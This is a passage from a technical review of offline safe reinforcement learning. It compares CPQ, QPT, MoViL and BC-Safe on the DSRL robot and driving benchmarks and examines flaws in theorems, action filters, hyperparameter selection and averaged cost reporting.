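Hu and colleagues' tests show how the training terms and the execution filter combine. On a simulated hopping robot, normalised reward and cost changed as follows:

| Version | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| Execution filter only | 0.56 | 0.60 |
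| Training terms only | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Both | 0.88 | 0.45 |

On a driving task, the training terms again helped more than the filter, and adding the filter to them made little difference. These terms are penalties, not masks, so the comparison only suggests what a training mask would do. The result fits the two-street example, where a filter can choose only among the actions that an unfiltered policy proposes.

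### What QPT's theorem adds

Hu and colleagues also give a theorem about the training terms, but it does not cover the filter. It assumes that rewards and costs are 0 or 1, that the targets fall consistently as rewards and costs occur, and that at least a fraction α of the logged behaviour from each starting state achieves the target total. It also assumes that outcomes are nearly deterministic, meaning that for any state and action, the outcome differs from a fixed prediction with probability at most ε.

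Finally, it assumes that the training terms raise the probability of choosing the lowest-cost action by at least σ at every step. For an episode of H steps, the theorem claims that expected cost exceeds the optimum by at most

ε(1/α + 3)H² − Hσ

with a matching result for reward. The first term comes from earlier work on imitation with a target return, and the second is the claimed gain from the critics.

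The first term is large unless the environment is almost perfectly predictable. With H = 1,000, α = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, it is 13,000, although an episode cannot cost more than 1,000. The second term has a more basic problem, because when ε = 0 and σ is positive, it puts the bound on the policy's cost below the optimum, which is impossible. The proof subtracts σ at every step as though each better choice reduced the cost by a full unit, but at a given step it may be impossible to reduce the cost at all. The theorem also assumes that the critics improve the choice of action, which is what a user would want it to prove.

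### When no candidate passes

A filter may find no passing action because the car is in an infeasible state, because the critic is too pessimistic, or because safe actions exist but none is among the policy's candidates. If 5 per cent of the policy's possible actions are safe, ten independent candidates will include no safe action 60 per cent of the time, and 50 candidates will include none 8 per cent of the time.

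FOCAL then takes the candidate with the lowest hazard. QPT's published algorithm has no rule for this case, so an implementer must supply one. MoViL starts from a policy that imitates the most rewarding fifth of the low-cost drives. It takes that policy's average action if two classifiers both estimate at least a 99 per cent chance of a safe continuation. Otherwise it generates nine variations of that action and takes the one of the ten with the lowest predicted cost.

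MoViL's fallback does not run the safety classifiers on the variations, so it can miss one that would have passed. Its cost critic also assumes that the original drivers take over after the chosen action, so an action that needs careful driving afterwards may look worse than it is.

### Why more candidates can mean more danger

Generating more candidates makes it likelier that one of them is safe, but also that an unsafe one passes by mistake. In the earlier example of noisy cost estimates, an action with a true cost of 1.5 had a 16 per cent chance of passing a threshold of l = 1. If unsafe candidates also have the highest rewards, the filter picks one whenever any of them passes:

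| Unsafe candidates | One cost critic | Larger of two estimates | Smaller of two estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 3% | 29% |
| 5 | 58% | 12% | 82% |
| 25 | 99% | 47% | Over 99.9% |

A critic that judges 84 per cent of unsafe actions correctly gives almost no protection when the filter is given 25 of them, because the filter keeps any that the critic wrongly judges safe. Using the larger of two cost estimates helps considerably, and FOCAL does this for hazard. QPT uses the smaller of two cost estimates in its backups, which makes it more likely to underestimate cost, the more dangerous error.

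These figures assume that the errors are independent. Candidates from one policy are often similar, so the critic tends to make similar errors on them, and extra candidates add less risk. In Hu and colleagues' test on a driving task, normalised cost did not rise steadily with the number of candidates. It was 0.84 with one candidate, 0.90 with 30 and 0.80 with 100. Reward peaked at 0.52 with 30 candidates and fell to 0.48 with 100, which they attribute partly to biased critics. QPT's candidates differ only in their target reward, so this test is weak evidence about filters that search more widely.

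MoViL's results hint at the same effect. When the average action fails its check, the method falls back on the candidate with the lowest predicted cost. On eight simulated robot tasks, a version that always took that candidate had a higher measured cost than the full method. Searching for the lowest prediction at every step gives the critic's underestimates more chances to affect which action is chosen, although the candidates may also have been worse than the average action they replaced.

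## How do the methods perform in tests?

Xu and colleagues first tested CPQ on three robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker and a running robot called the half-cheetah. At each step, the policy chooses how much torque to apply at every joint. The cost of a step is the amount of torque, because heavy use shortens a motor's life.

The dataset for each robot contains two million transitions. Half come from a safe policy with low reward, trained online under a discounted cost limit of l = 30. The other half come from a policy that was trained for reward alone and broke the limit.

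Xu and colleagues compared CPQ with BCQ-Lagrangian, BEAR-Lagrangian and the method of Le and colleagues, which they adapted to continuous actions. They also compared it with BC-Safe, which trains a policy to imitate logged actions (behaviour cloning), using only the safe policy's half of the data.

Xu and colleagues report that CPQ earned more reward than the two Lagrangian methods while staying within the limit. Le and colleagues' method diverged on all three robots, which Xu and colleagues attribute to large errors in the values of OOD actions. The paper presents these results as learning curves, not a table of scores, so readers can compare them only roughly with later measurements.

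Torque is an easy cost to learn because it depends directly on the action and rises smoothly with it. A network can therefore extrapolate the immediate cost of an unseen action fairly well. Collisions are harder to predict because they depend on where the other cars are, and a small change in steering can decide whether one happens. The data also suited CPQ because the only safe examples had low reward. Cloning those examples could not do much better than the policy that produced them, but a method that combined both halves of the data could.

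### The DSRL benchmark

Most later comparisons use DSRL, the benchmark that *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* introduced in 2023. It has 38 datasets with about 75,000 trajectories. Twenty-one of the datasets come from Safety-Gymnasium, where simulated robots push boxes, press buttons or run under a speed limit. Eight come from Bullet-Safety-Gym, which has similar tasks with shorter episodes, and nine come from MetaDrive.

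The benchmark's developers produced the data by training online safe learning algorithms under many cost limits and pooling the trajectories. They then removed some of the trajectories that had nearly the same total reward and cost. The data therefore include many trade-offs between reward and cost, including trajectories from good policies for strict limits.

In the 2023 tests, every method was trained under three limits: κ = 10, 20 and 40 for Bullet-Safety-Gym and MetaDrive, and κ = 20, 40 and 80 for Safety-Gymnasium. Each score is the average normalised result over the three limits, with three training runs per limit and 20 test episodes per run.

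A policy can violate the strictest limit and still count as safe under this average. Suppose a policy ignores the limit and always has an episode cost of 17. Its normalised cost is 1.7 at κ = 10, 0.85 at κ = 20 and 0.43 at κ = 40. The average is 0.99, which counts as safe.

### CPQ against cloned safe trajectories

BC-Safe in DSRL imitates all logged trajectories whose total cost is within the limit, whichever policy produced them. It has no critics, penalty or mask. The 2023 averages were:

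| Task group | CPQ reward | CPQ cost | BC-Safe reward | BC-Safe cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium | 0.27 | 2.79 | 0.34 | 0.75 |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym | 0.33 | 1.12 | 0.52 | 0.82 |
| MetaDrive | −0.06 | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.58 |

BC-Safe earned more reward than CPQ in every group, and its average cost was below the limit in each. BC-Safe met the limit on 23 of the 29 robot tasks, and CPQ met it on 11. CPQ both met the limit and earned more reward than BC-Safe on only five of them.

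CPQ exceeded the cost limit on some tasks and earned very little reward on others. On PointButton1, where a robot must press buttons among hazards, it earned the highest reward of the seven methods tested, 0.69, but its cost was 3.2 times the limit. On a running task with a four-legged robot, its cost was zero, but its normalised reward was −1.01, and a negative score means a return below the lowest on record for the task. CPQ's average reward on the MetaDrive driving tasks was also negative. A car can avoid most collisions by hardly moving, but it then earns little reward.

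BC-Safe's advantage probably comes largely from the data. DSRL's trajectories come from policies trained under many cost limits, so the safe ones include drives with good rewards. This leaves less to gain from joining safe segments of different trajectories, and a method that tries to join them is vulnerable to errors in its critics. If every complete trajectory in a log broke the limit, BC-Safe would have nothing to imitate, although the log might still contain enough safe segments to build a safe policy.

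Most methods had lower costs when they had more trajectories, and the safety of CPQ and BCQ-Lagrangian depended noticeably on the number. In another test, the developers relabelled up to 10 per cent of the high-cost trajectories as low-cost and high-reward to imitate faulty records. On Safety-Gymnasium, CPQ's reward fell sharply and its cost rose. This result is plausible because CPQ compares a learned cost with a fixed threshold, and false labels lower its cost estimates for dangerous actions.

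### Different settings under the same name

The 2023 tests used some different settings from those of Xu and colleagues. The critics' learning rate was the same, 0.001, but the policy's was 0.0001 instead of 0.00001. On the robot tasks, training lasted 100,000 steps instead of 500,000.

The policy therefore learned ten times as fast relative to the cost critic, which had less time to raise its cost estimates for newly proposed actions. This could explain some of the violations in DSRL, but none of the published comparisons changed only the learning rate, which would be needed to confirm it.

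The developers point out that the Circle tasks in Safety-Gymnasium and Bullet-Safety-Gym have almost identical definitions, yet many methods are safe only in Bullet-Safety-Gym. They suggest that its shorter episodes make training easier. Episode length may also matter for CPQ because, if an implementation derives l from κ with FSRL's formula, longer episodes give a lower l, which requires a more accurate critic.

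### Results at a limit of 10

Two papers from 2026 compare CPQ with newer methods at κ = 10. Hu and colleagues, who developed QPT, tested on all 38 datasets and state that they ran the baselines themselves with DSRL's code. *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced MoViL, uses the 17 Bullet-Safety-Gym and MetaDrive datasets. It does not say who ran the baselines or how their settings were chosen. Both papers average over three training runs with 20 test episodes each.

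Each cell below gives average normalised reward, then average normalised cost:

| Source of the scores | Method | Safety-Gymnasium | Bullet-Safety-Gym | MetaDrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | CPQ | 0.24 / 3.45 | 0.39 / 0.29 | −0.05 / 0.10 |
| | BC-Safe | 0.36 / 0.74 | 0.58 / 0.44 | 0.36 / 0.13 |
| | FISOR | 0.31 / 2.01 | 0.42 / 0.14 | 0.49 / 0.20 |
| | QPT | 0.42 / 0.69 | 0.62 / 0.60 | 0.71 / 0.84 |
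| MoViL's paper | CPQ | Not tested | 0.33 / 3.10 | −0.06 / 0.12 |
| | FISOR | Not tested | 0.43 / 0.17 | 0.40 / 0.38 |
| | LSPC | Not tested | 0.50 / 0.88 | 0.71 / 1.09 |
| | MoViL | Not tested | 0.56 / 0.04 | 0.58 / 0.03 |

In both papers and the 2023 benchmark, CPQ is safe on MetaDrive but makes almost no progress. All the newer methods drive much better, so the data contain enough for a policy to learn to drive.

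QPT and MoViL are the only methods in the table that met the limit on every task in their tests. QPT earned more reward on average, but MoViL had a far lower cost. Neither paper tested both methods, so this comparison is only fair if the two sets of runs were alike. FISOR scored similarly in both sets on Bullet-Safety-Gym, which suggests that they may be, but CPQ's scores differed, which suggests that they are not.

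FISOR and MoViL try to avoid every violation, whereas QPT takes a cost target and may incur costs up to that target, so comparing their rewards at κ = 10 favours QPT. However, in the tests by Hu and colleagues, FISOR's costs on the two PointCircle tasks were about 12 times the limit.

Koirala and colleagues report that LSPC stayed safe and surpassed existing methods on benchmark data, but in MoViL's paper, LSPC exceeded the limit on eight of the 17 tasks. A different width w for the permitted codes could explain the conflict, but MoViL's paper does not give its value.

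Neither set of tests includes FOCAL or B2R (boundary-to-region supervision, 2025), so it is unknown how they compare with QPT and MoViL. B2R trains a sequence model that conditions its actions on reward and cost signals.

### How much of the progress comes from imitation?

BC-Safe is still competitive at κ = 10. In the tests by Hu and colleagues, it was safe on 37 of the 38 tasks, compared with 27 for CPQ. On Bullet-Safety-Gym, QPT's average reward was only 0.04 higher than BC-Safe's, and its cost was also higher. On three of the four Button tasks, QPT's rewards were negative and lower than BC-Safe's. QPT's large gain was on MetaDrive, where it earned about twice as much reward as BC-Safe.

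Part of QPT's success also comes from imitating safe trajectories. The user sets a target reward and a target cost, but the log may contain no trajectory that achieves both. Hu and colleagues therefore add relabelled copies of the most rewarding trajectory within the cost target, so that the policy learns to imitate it when both targets can't be met together.

On the simulated hopper, a plain transformer without the relabelled copies or the critics had a reward of 0.04 and a cost of 1.49. Adding only the copies raised the reward to 0.54 and lowered the cost to 0.65, close to BC-Safe's 0.58 and 0.45. The critics also contributed a good deal, giving a reward of 0.66 without the copies and 0.88 with them in the full method, QPT.

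MoViL also starts from a cloned policy. On Bullet-Safety-Gym, this policy earned more reward without any safety check than the full method did, and its average cost was close to the limit but did not exceed it. Adding the check lowered both cost and reward.

Given these results, BC-Safe is a better baseline than CPQ. A new method can beat CPQ on MetaDrive if it drives the car at all, but if it does not beat BC-Safe, its learned critics have added nothing useful.

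### Two accounts of CPQ

On Bullet-Safety-Gym, CPQ's average cost is 0.29 in the tests by Hu and colleagues and 3.10 in MoViL's paper. One account describes a safe method, the other a method that triples the permitted cost. The individual scores, again with reward first, show where they part:

| Task | 2023 benchmark, three limits | Hu and colleagues, κ = 10 | MoViL's paper, κ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
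| BallRun | 0.22 / 1.27 | 0.33 / 0.00 | 0.85 / 13.67 |
| CarRun | 0.95 / 1.79 | 0.98 / 0.23 | 0.75 / 0.52 |
| DroneRun | 0.33 / 3.52 | 0.46 / 0.00 | 0.26 / 0.44 |
| AntRun | 0.03 / 0.02 | 0.09 / 0.46 | 0.13 / 0.01 |
| BallCircle | 0.64 / 0.76 | 0.71 / 0.30 | 0.40 / 4.37 |
| CarCircle | 0.71 / 0.33 | 0.73 / 0.89 | 0.49 / 4.48 |
| DroneCircle | −0.22 / 1.28 | −0.20 / 0.45 | −0.27 / 1.29 |
| AntCircle | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.02 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 |

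BallRun accounts for more than half of CPQ's total cost in MoViL's paper. Without BallRun, CPQ's average costs are 0.33 and 1.59, so the two papers' results still conflict on whether CPQ is safe.

On BallRun, a normalised cost of 13.67 at κ = 10 means an average episode cost of about 137, while the other paper measured a cost of zero. Random variation between test episodes cannot explain this difference, so the policies must behave differently.

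MoViL's figures do not fit the 2023 results either. Costs are never negative, so with an average of 1.27 over three limits, the normalised cost at κ = 10 can be at most 3.81, three times the average. MoViL's paper gives 13.67. It also gives figures above 4 for BallCircle and CarCircle, where the corresponding maximums are 2.28 and 0.99. The two sets of runs must have used different code or settings, or produced very different policies by chance. Taking the scores from an earlier paper with a lower κ would also raise the normalised costs.

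As Hu and colleagues explain, their scores are low because they report, for each method, the configuration with the highest reward among those whose measured cost was below the limit. If none was below the limit, they report the one with the lowest cost. They do not say how many configurations they tried or how these differed.

Such a rule should lower the costs of other baselines too, and the two papers' averages are consistent with this. The papers share four baselines (CPQ, BCQ-Lagrangian, FISOR and the constrained decision transformer, a sequence model) and two groups of tasks. Hu and colleagues report the lower cost in all eight comparisons. The gap is largest for BCQ-Lagrangian on MetaDrive (0.64 against 4.37) and smallest for CPQ on MetaDrive.

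Hu and colleagues probably reused some of their Safety-Gymnasium scores from the 2023 results instead of measuring them again. For CPQ, BCQ-Lagrangian and a third baseline, the rewards and costs on all four Button tasks match those results to two decimal places. The 2023 results are averages over cost limits of 20, 40 and 80, so independent runs at κ = 10 would be very unlikely to reproduce all 12 reward-cost pairs.

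The difference matters because a stricter limit raises normalised cost. If CPQ's episode cost on PointButton1 was the same under all three limits in 2023, it was about 110. At κ = 10, that would give a normalised cost of 11 rather than 3.2. CPQ could therefore perform worse on these tasks than the 2026 table suggests.

Hu and colleagues say that CPQ earned high rewards by compromising safety on CarGoal1 and CarGoal2, but they report reward scores of only 0.33 and 0.10 for it on those tasks. The 2023 scores were 0.79 and 0.65.

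It is still unclear which account is right. To settle this, someone would have to run CPQ with the original code and settings at κ = 10 and publish every run. For now, the three sources agree closely only on the MetaDrive result.

### Choosing settings with live rollouts

A rollout is an episode in which the policy acts in the environment. All these papers use rollouts to measure the final policy, which is unavoidable. Several also use them to choose the policy or its settings, which a developer with only logged data cannot do.

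Xu and colleagues ran ten test episodes after every 5,000 of the 500,000 training steps, or 1,000 episodes per training run. Comparing the three candidate percentiles for the detector's threshold on one robot would take 3,000 episodes, even with only one run for each. These episodes take only computing time in a simulator, but on a road they would be 3,000 drives with policies nobody had shown to be safe, which is the risk that offline learning is meant to avoid.

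Selection also makes the reported cost too low. Suppose a developer tries 20 configurations, each with a true average cost of 12 against a limit of 10. Episode costs have a standard deviation of 10, and the developer runs 20 episodes per configuration. Each configuration has about a 19 per cent chance of measuring below the limit by luck. There is a 98 per cent chance that at least one does, and the developer then reports that method as safe even though its true average cost exceeds the limit.

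Choosing the configuration with the highest reward among those that appear safe makes this worse when riskier policies earn more reward. The same problem arises when a filter picks the most rewarding action from many candidates with noisy cost estimates, but in choosing a configuration, the noise comes from the test episodes.

QPT's scores show how close to the limit this kind of selection can bring a method. Of its 38 normalised costs, 13 lie between 0.90 and 0.99 and none is above 1, though Hu and colleagues do not say whether they applied the rule to QPT as well as to the baselines. They report the variation between training runs for two tasks, and the standard deviations were small (0.03 and 0.04), so these results may be repeatable. But for the tasks at 0.98 or 0.99, even a small increase in a fresh test would change the verdict from safe to unsafe.

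Running a fresh set of test episodes once, after all choices are final, would remove the bias from the score. The procedure would still not be offline, because earlier rollouts guided those choices.

MoViL uses rollouts more sparingly. Its developers compared values of p_min, the share of safe actions that a state needs to stay in the safe set, on two robot tasks and one driving task. On DroneCircle, raising p_min from 0.005 to 0.2 cut both cost and reward, but at 0.3 the cost rose again. They used 0.1 for all 17 tasks. The final scores include the three tuning tasks, so the other 14 give a fairer idea of how well one fixed setting works on tasks it wasn't tuned on. The 2023 benchmark likewise used the same settings for the constrained decision transformer on every task.

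Tuning on some tasks and testing on others is a reasonable way to judge a method's default settings. A developer could then train on a new log with those defaults and no rollouts. However, the new task may not resemble the old ones, and the results for p_min on DroneCircle suggest that the best setting can vary.

### What an average cost can hide

A car can have accidents and still have a normalised cost below 1. QPT averaged 0.84 on MetaDrive, which is an episode cost of 8.4 against a limit of 10. Whether that is acceptable depends on the limit, which would be lower for a real car.

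The average also doesn't show how the cost is spread over the drives. An average of 8.4 passes the benchmark's test whether five drives in six have no incident and the sixth has a cost of about 50, or three drives in four have a cost of 11, just over the limit, and the rest have almost none.

Because costs are never negative, the share of episodes above the cost limit can be no larger than the average normalised cost. With MoViL's average of 0.03 on MetaDrive, at most 3 per cent of the measured drives exceeded the limit of 10. For QPT, the bound is 84 per cent. CPQ's low cost on MetaDrive also gives a low bound, even though its policy barely drives.

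Averaging over tasks can hide violations of the cost limit. LSPC exceeded the limit on four of the eight Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks, by up to 83 per cent, but its average cost of 0.88 was within the limit because its costs on BallRun, CarRun and CarCircle were very low.

A policy with a measured cost of zero may still be unsafe. Each training run produces a different policy, and each policy is tested for only 20 episodes. A policy that collides in one drive in ten will complete 20 drives without a collision about 12 per cent of the time. The share of episodes over the limit and the cost of the worst episode would show the risk more clearly, but the 2023 and 2026 tables contain only averages.

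### From simulators to real systems

Every score above comes from a simulator. The logs are simulated too, and the policies that produced them were trained in the same simulator that later tests the new policy. The simulator also computes the exact cost of each step. A log from a factory or a hospital would have missing records and disputed labels, and CPQ's results with relabelled trajectories suggest that such errors could seriously harm its performance.

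BCRL's simulator is based on a log of real ship movements, which is the closest thing to field data in this literature. However, the new policy itself was tested in simulation.

Industrial control partly motivated CPQ. Its three authors also worked on *DeepThermal* (2021), which applies offline reinforcement learning to combustion in thermal power plants. Xu and colleagues class *DeepThermal* as a model-based method, meaning one that learns a model of how the system responds, so it is not evidence about CPQ's penalty or mask. DSRL's developers list relying on three simulators as a limitation and ask others to contribute real data. They mention healthcare only as an area where offline learning raises questions of ethics and fairness.

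A field test would also need far more episodes than these benchmarks use. A developer would need about 3,000 collision-free drives to show with 95 per cent confidence that a policy collides on at most one drive in 1,000. The 2026 scores at κ = 10 come from 60 episodes per task, spread over three policies, and the 2023 scores come from 180 episodes per task.
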